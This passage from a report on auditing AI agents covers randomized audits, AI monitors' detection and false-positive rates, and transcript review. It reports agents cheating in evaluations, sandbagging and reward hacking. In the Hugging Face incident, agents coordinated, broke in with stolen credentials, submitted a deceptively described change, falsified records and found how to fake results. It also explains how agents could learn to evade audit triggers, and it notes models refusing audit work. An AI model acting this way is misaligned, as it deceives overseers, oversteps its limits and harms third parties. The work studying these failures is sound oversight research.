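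Keeping the draw private greatly changes the odds. Suppose the auditor secretly picks four of the 12 rounds to audit, and an audit always exposes an inflated figure.

| Rounds in which the company inflates its figure | Chance of escaping every audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

The overseer can publish the audit rate, and deterrence may depend on doing so, but the choice of tasks to audit has to stay secret until the work is finished. This can be difficult with an AI agent, which may learn to recognize audited tasks if they run in a slightly different environment or come only from certain projects.

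Burnat and Davidson also showed that a company can evade audits, even when every round is audited, if it controls how much evidence there is. Their auditor allows for sampling error, which is about 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for a sample of 100. A company that cuts its sample to 100 can therefore inflate its figure by five points every time without being flagged. Requiring a minimum sample exposed the inflation at the first audit, but did nothing against a company that knew the audit schedule. For an agent, the equivalent would be a minimum record of its actions, so that it cannot weaken an audit by recording less.

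A model can also learn to avoid the condition that triggers an audit. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* included audits triggered by a large disagreement between two graders. During training, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, though the difference could be due to chance. Any evasion was small, and the targeted audits produced better answers than random audits at about the same planned rate, with the answers winning 73.1% of comparisons instead of 70.8%. The share of answers that triggered an audit also rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, which increased the work of auditing.

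### Monitoring that adds work but not compliance

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can redesign its harmful conduct after each sanction, which forces the regulator to detect it again. When sanctions are limited, the firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognizes it, or keep redesigning indefinitely. More monitoring stops the endless redesign only if it crosses a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can lead to more redesigns and more enforcement work without reducing total harm.

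Suppose, as a simplified example, that a harmful practice earns the firm 10 a month and each detection costs it 30 in sanctions and redesign.

| Average time to detection | Firm's gain from each version | Firm's response | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 100 | Redesigns every time | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 40 | Redesigns every time | 3 |
| Under 3 months | Under 30 | Stops once caught | None after the first |

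Cutting the time to detection from ten months to four gives the regulator two and a half times as many cases, but the harm continues uninterrupted. Another redesign becomes unprofitable only if the regulator detects each version in under three months. If AI reduced the firm's cost per detection from 30 to 20, that limit would fall to two months. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the required speed of detection rises when the firm uses AI to redesign more cheaply.

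*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article on the same problem, stresses how quickly an agency learns to recognize a new pattern of conduct. A developer who patches one shortcut at a time is in a similar position, since a model in training can easily try thousands of alternatives. The number of shortcuts caught is therefore a poor measure of progress. A check that recognizes many kinds of shortcut, or a change that removes the reward for all of them, is more likely to cross the threshold.

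Jin and colleagues add that when people review what an AI monitor flags, its false positives matter as much as its detection rate. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, 50 of them with shortcuts, and reviewers can examine 50 flags chosen at random. A monitor that catches 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest work leads them to about 24 shortcuts. One that catches 95% but wrongly flags 10% leads them to about 17, because two-thirds of its flags are honest work.

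## Auditing agents' transcripts in practice, 2026

An agent's test score can be much too high or much too low, and often only the transcript shows which. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from published evaluations. Some agents scored too high because they found the answers online or altered the code that graded them. Others scored too low because they lacked a necessary tool or because the grader rejected correct work.

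### What test scores leave out

One case study used a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent deals with airline customers, looks up records and follows a written company policy. The score was the chance that an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row, and 13 leading models averaged 20.8%. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and with tasks that better models failed more often than weaker ones. They gave AI judges the transcripts without the grades, asked whether each answer should have passed, and checked the results by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine contradicted the company policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The models averaged 40.0% on the remaining 25 tasks.

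These two averages imply that agents reliably passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks, so the outcome check was rejecting a lot of good work. The search started from failures, so it was less likely to find faults that let bad answers pass. The corrected score could therefore still be too high.

The transcripts also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar overall scores. In the 13 sound tasks where a simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline would care whether an agent fails by giving up or by paying a refund it shouldn't, but both failures lower the pass rate equally.

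One objection is that an evaluator with a fixed budget would learn more by running extra tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a transcript takes much less computing than producing it. Suppose an agent works for 100 steps and its transcript grows evenly to a million tokens. If the agent rereads everything at each step, it processes about 50 million tokens, while a judge that reads the finished transcript once processes one million. (Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which narrows the gap.)

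AISI reviewed transcripts from its own hacking tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. It found that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat by breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model set off a security alert by trying to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service.

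AISI used a language model to look for cheating in each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model misses some cases. Asking the agents was less reliable, since they did not consistently admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't discuss the cheating either, though some agents considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, which slows its work.

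### The Hugging Face incident

During a July 2026 hacking test called ExploitGym, some OpenAI agents tried to falsify their transcripts, and agents also broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and submit a "flag", text that proves it got in. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way.

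METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce valid flags without doing the tasks. They held back from using this method because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, although it would have accepted the false results.

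The agents' transcripts show that they broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make it accept results they had not earned. Someone who saw only the break-in might assume that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

Some agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents had not learned to guard against a scorer reading them. If so, this practice helped preserve the evidence that explained the attack.

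*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, by the economists Gans and Holden (2026), traces the incident partly to a weak penalty. An agent that expected disqualification could lose at most its credit for the task. On an impossible task it had no credit to lose, so cheating was never worse than stopping. This corresponds to $F=0$ in the running example, where the deterrence threshold $g/(g+F)$ is 1, so only certain detection removes the gain. Credit for stopping would have given the agents something to lose.

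Gans and Holden also show that a heavier penalty cannot make up for rare audits if agents can find out in advance which tasks the overseer will audit. Suppose finding out costs an agent $k$. It can then take the shortcut only on unaudited tasks, for an average gain of $(1-a)g-k$ at audit rate $a$. To make this unprofitable, the overseer needs

$$a \ge 1-\frac{k}{g}.$$

With a gain of 1 and a cost of 0.1, the overseer must audit 90% of tasks, no matter how large the penalty is. A scorer whose rules never change is similarly open to exploitation, because an agent that learns its rules once can exploit them on every task.

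### What the investigation cost

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, put the total length at roughly 10,000 novels. Three people each reading one novel a day would need about nine years to read that much.

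The investigators instead had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of API credits (payment for the use of a model) that OpenAI supplied free. That is about $300 per transcript, not counting the investigators' time. A routine audit would probably cost less, because the money also covered repeated readings, analysis of more than 70,000 messages and files, and some work that went wrong. Processing speed was also a limit, and OpenAI had to raise it from 40 million to 400 million tokens of text a minute.

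The investigators had limited access. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and supplied all the data. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they received a much broader set for the third. They could not run the main model involved, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training or whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, this removed nothing important to its conclusions.

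To test whether the data was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages, but that because individual transcripts had gaps, the dataset covered a little over 90% of the activity.

METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. It acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its findings. The plant auditors in Gujarat faced a related problem, but they had a much stronger reason to please the firms they audited.

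### Errors by AI auditors

The AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person with enough time would mostly have avoided. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also wrote over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, so the investigators had to accept much of the analysis without checking it.

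The analysts also often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, but the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

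Reasoning text can therefore mislead an auditor even when nobody has trained the agent to hide anything, because it includes the agent's justification for what it did. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) likewise reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue. An auditor could guard against this by describing the agent's actions before reading its reasons, though METR did not test that.

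The analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no sign that they had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

AI auditors' error rates are easier to measure on transcripts that people have already labelled. In October 2025, METR described a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and released 7,179 of them. People had reviewed 2,690 of the full collection. The best AI monitors caught 80–90% of the misconduct while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. Access to the agent's reasoning made little difference to catching reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. It helped a great deal in catching sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does worse than it can, because poor work looks much the same whether or not it is deliberate.

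A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated these tests with newer models as auditors. At the same 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditor caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Catching more required accepting a higher false positive rate.

These results are close to the 90% and 5% used for process audits in the running example, but they may not hold in ordinary use. For the clearest cases of sandbagging, METR told a model to underperform, and another model then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious. Detection rates can also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening.

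Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are not good enough where an overseer must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second part holds only if misconduct is fairly common or the overseer knows the false positive rate very precisely. If an auditor catches a share $d$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest work, and it flags a share $r$ of all transcripts, the violation rate is

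$$p=\frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

The table shows what happens when $d$ is 80% and $f$ is really 5%, but the overseer's estimate of $f$ is off by one percentage point.

| True violation rate | Transcripts flagged | Estimate if the overseer assumes $f=4\%$ | Estimate if the overseer assumes $f=6\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 21.1% | 18.9% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 2.3% | Below zero |

When one transcript in a hundred contains a violation, most flags are false, so a small error in the estimated false positive rate causes a large error in the estimated number of violations. People then have to check a sample of the flagged transcripts, which offsets some of the effort that flagging saves.

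Some AI models also refuse to audit transcripts. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined to label the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's test, which stayed close to METR's original instructions. At OpenAI, safety filters interfered with the Hugging Face investigation until OpenAI turned them off for the investigators. An overseer needs to resolve such refusals and filter problems before an incident, because the transcripts that most need an audit are also the most likely to trigger a refusal.

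### Auditing only selected actions

A filter that needs little computation can select which of an agent's actions deserve a closer look. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a set of fixed rules as the filter. A rule can match a single action, such as a certain kind of command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, a language model reads the task and the agent's recent record before the action takes place, and the system can block it.

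The researchers started with one broad rule and a general instruction to the auditor. Another language model then revised both over five rounds, using examples of missed violations and false positives. They tested the result on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Policy | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
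| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before revision | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after revision | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Full auditing caught 66 unsafe runs, and the system with the revised gate caught 59 while using 69% fewer tokens. Full auditing caught ten that the gated system missed, so the gated system must have caught three that full auditing missed. The gate skipped the important action in five of those ten runs, and the auditor judged it too leniently in the other five.

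The lower false positive rate is less certain because it reflects only four wrongly flagged safe runs instead of eight. In an earlier check on different tasks, the revised system wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe runs. The auditor's safety filters also blocked some audit requests, mostly for malicious runs, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag, so part of the detection rate may come from the filters.

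If the same proportions held for the coding agent, a gated audit would cost about 6.1 instead of 20 and catch 80% of shortcuts instead of 90%. With $F=4$, the overseer would have to audit 25% of tasks instead of 22%, but the average cost per task would fall from 4.4 to 1.5.

As with other audit triggers, that saving disappears if the agent learns what the gate misses. In the test, the gate missed some clicks in a web browser because the record identified buttons only by number. Unlike later review, the gate can stop an action before it does harm, but it needs a record that the agent cannot alter. Zhang and colleagues assume such a record and store it outside the agent's reach. The falsified commands in the Hugging Face incident help justify this precaution.

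### Random samples and rare failures

An overseer who only wants to know whether something is going wrong can read a small random sample of transcripts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates sample sizes for a related kind of audit, and the same arithmetic applies to transcripts. The paper's auditors would question the staff responsible for AI-written research to check that somebody understands it, and work would stop if nobody did.

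If a share $p$ of items fail, a random audit finds no failure with probability $1-p$. If the items are independent, $n$ audits all find nothing with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a chance of at least $C$ of finding one or more failures, the auditor needs

$$1-(1-p)^n\ge C,$$

$$\text{that is,}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

When a quarter of items fail, an auditor needs to check at least 17 randomly chosen items to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If an audit recognizes only a share $d$ of failures, $pd$ replaces the failure rate $p$ in this calculation.

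| Share of items that fail | Audits for a 99% chance, if an audit always recognizes a failure | Audits for a 99% chance, if it recognizes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 44 | 49 |
| 5% | 90 | 101 |
| 1% | 459 | 510 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 5,115 |

For rare failures, the number of audits needed is roughly $4.6/p$, where $p$ is the failure rate, so halving the rate doubles the work. At METR's average of about $300 per transcript, 17 audits would cost about $5,000 and 459 would cost about $140,000. False positives add to the work. An auditor that wrongly flags 5% of honest transcripts would produce about 23 false flags in a sample of 459, alongside four or five real ones.

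A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 16% of items fail, 17 random audits still have about a 5% chance of finding no failures. Clustered failures weaken the evidence further, because 17 transcripts from the same few tasks may amount to only a few independent observations. Bodkin and colleagues suggest drawing some audits from each part of an organization, and an overseer of agents could similarly spread the sample across tasks.

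The Hugging Face incident shows how much timing matters when sampling transcripts. METR reports only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so this estimate assumes 40,000. A few hours after the first message, about 50 agents had found the message board, and an overseer would have needed about 3,700 random transcripts for a 99% chance of including one from those agents. Once 1,200 agents had joined, about 150 transcripts would have been enough, but by then the attack was under way.

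When failures are rare, it helps to read the transcripts most likely to contain them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. It also notes that reading a few turns on either side of a suspicious moment can be more useful than reading the whole transcript, which also shortens each audit.

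Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a violation, and a warning sign appears in 10% of all transcripts but in 40% of those with violations. The violation rate among marked transcripts is 4%, so auditing 113 of them gives a 99% chance of finding a violation, compared with 459 audits if transcripts are chosen at random from the whole set. If the audits of marked transcripts found no violations, auditors would learn almost nothing about the unmarked transcripts, which contain the other 60% of violations. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random even when warning signs guide the rest, so that auditors can track the overall failure rate over time.
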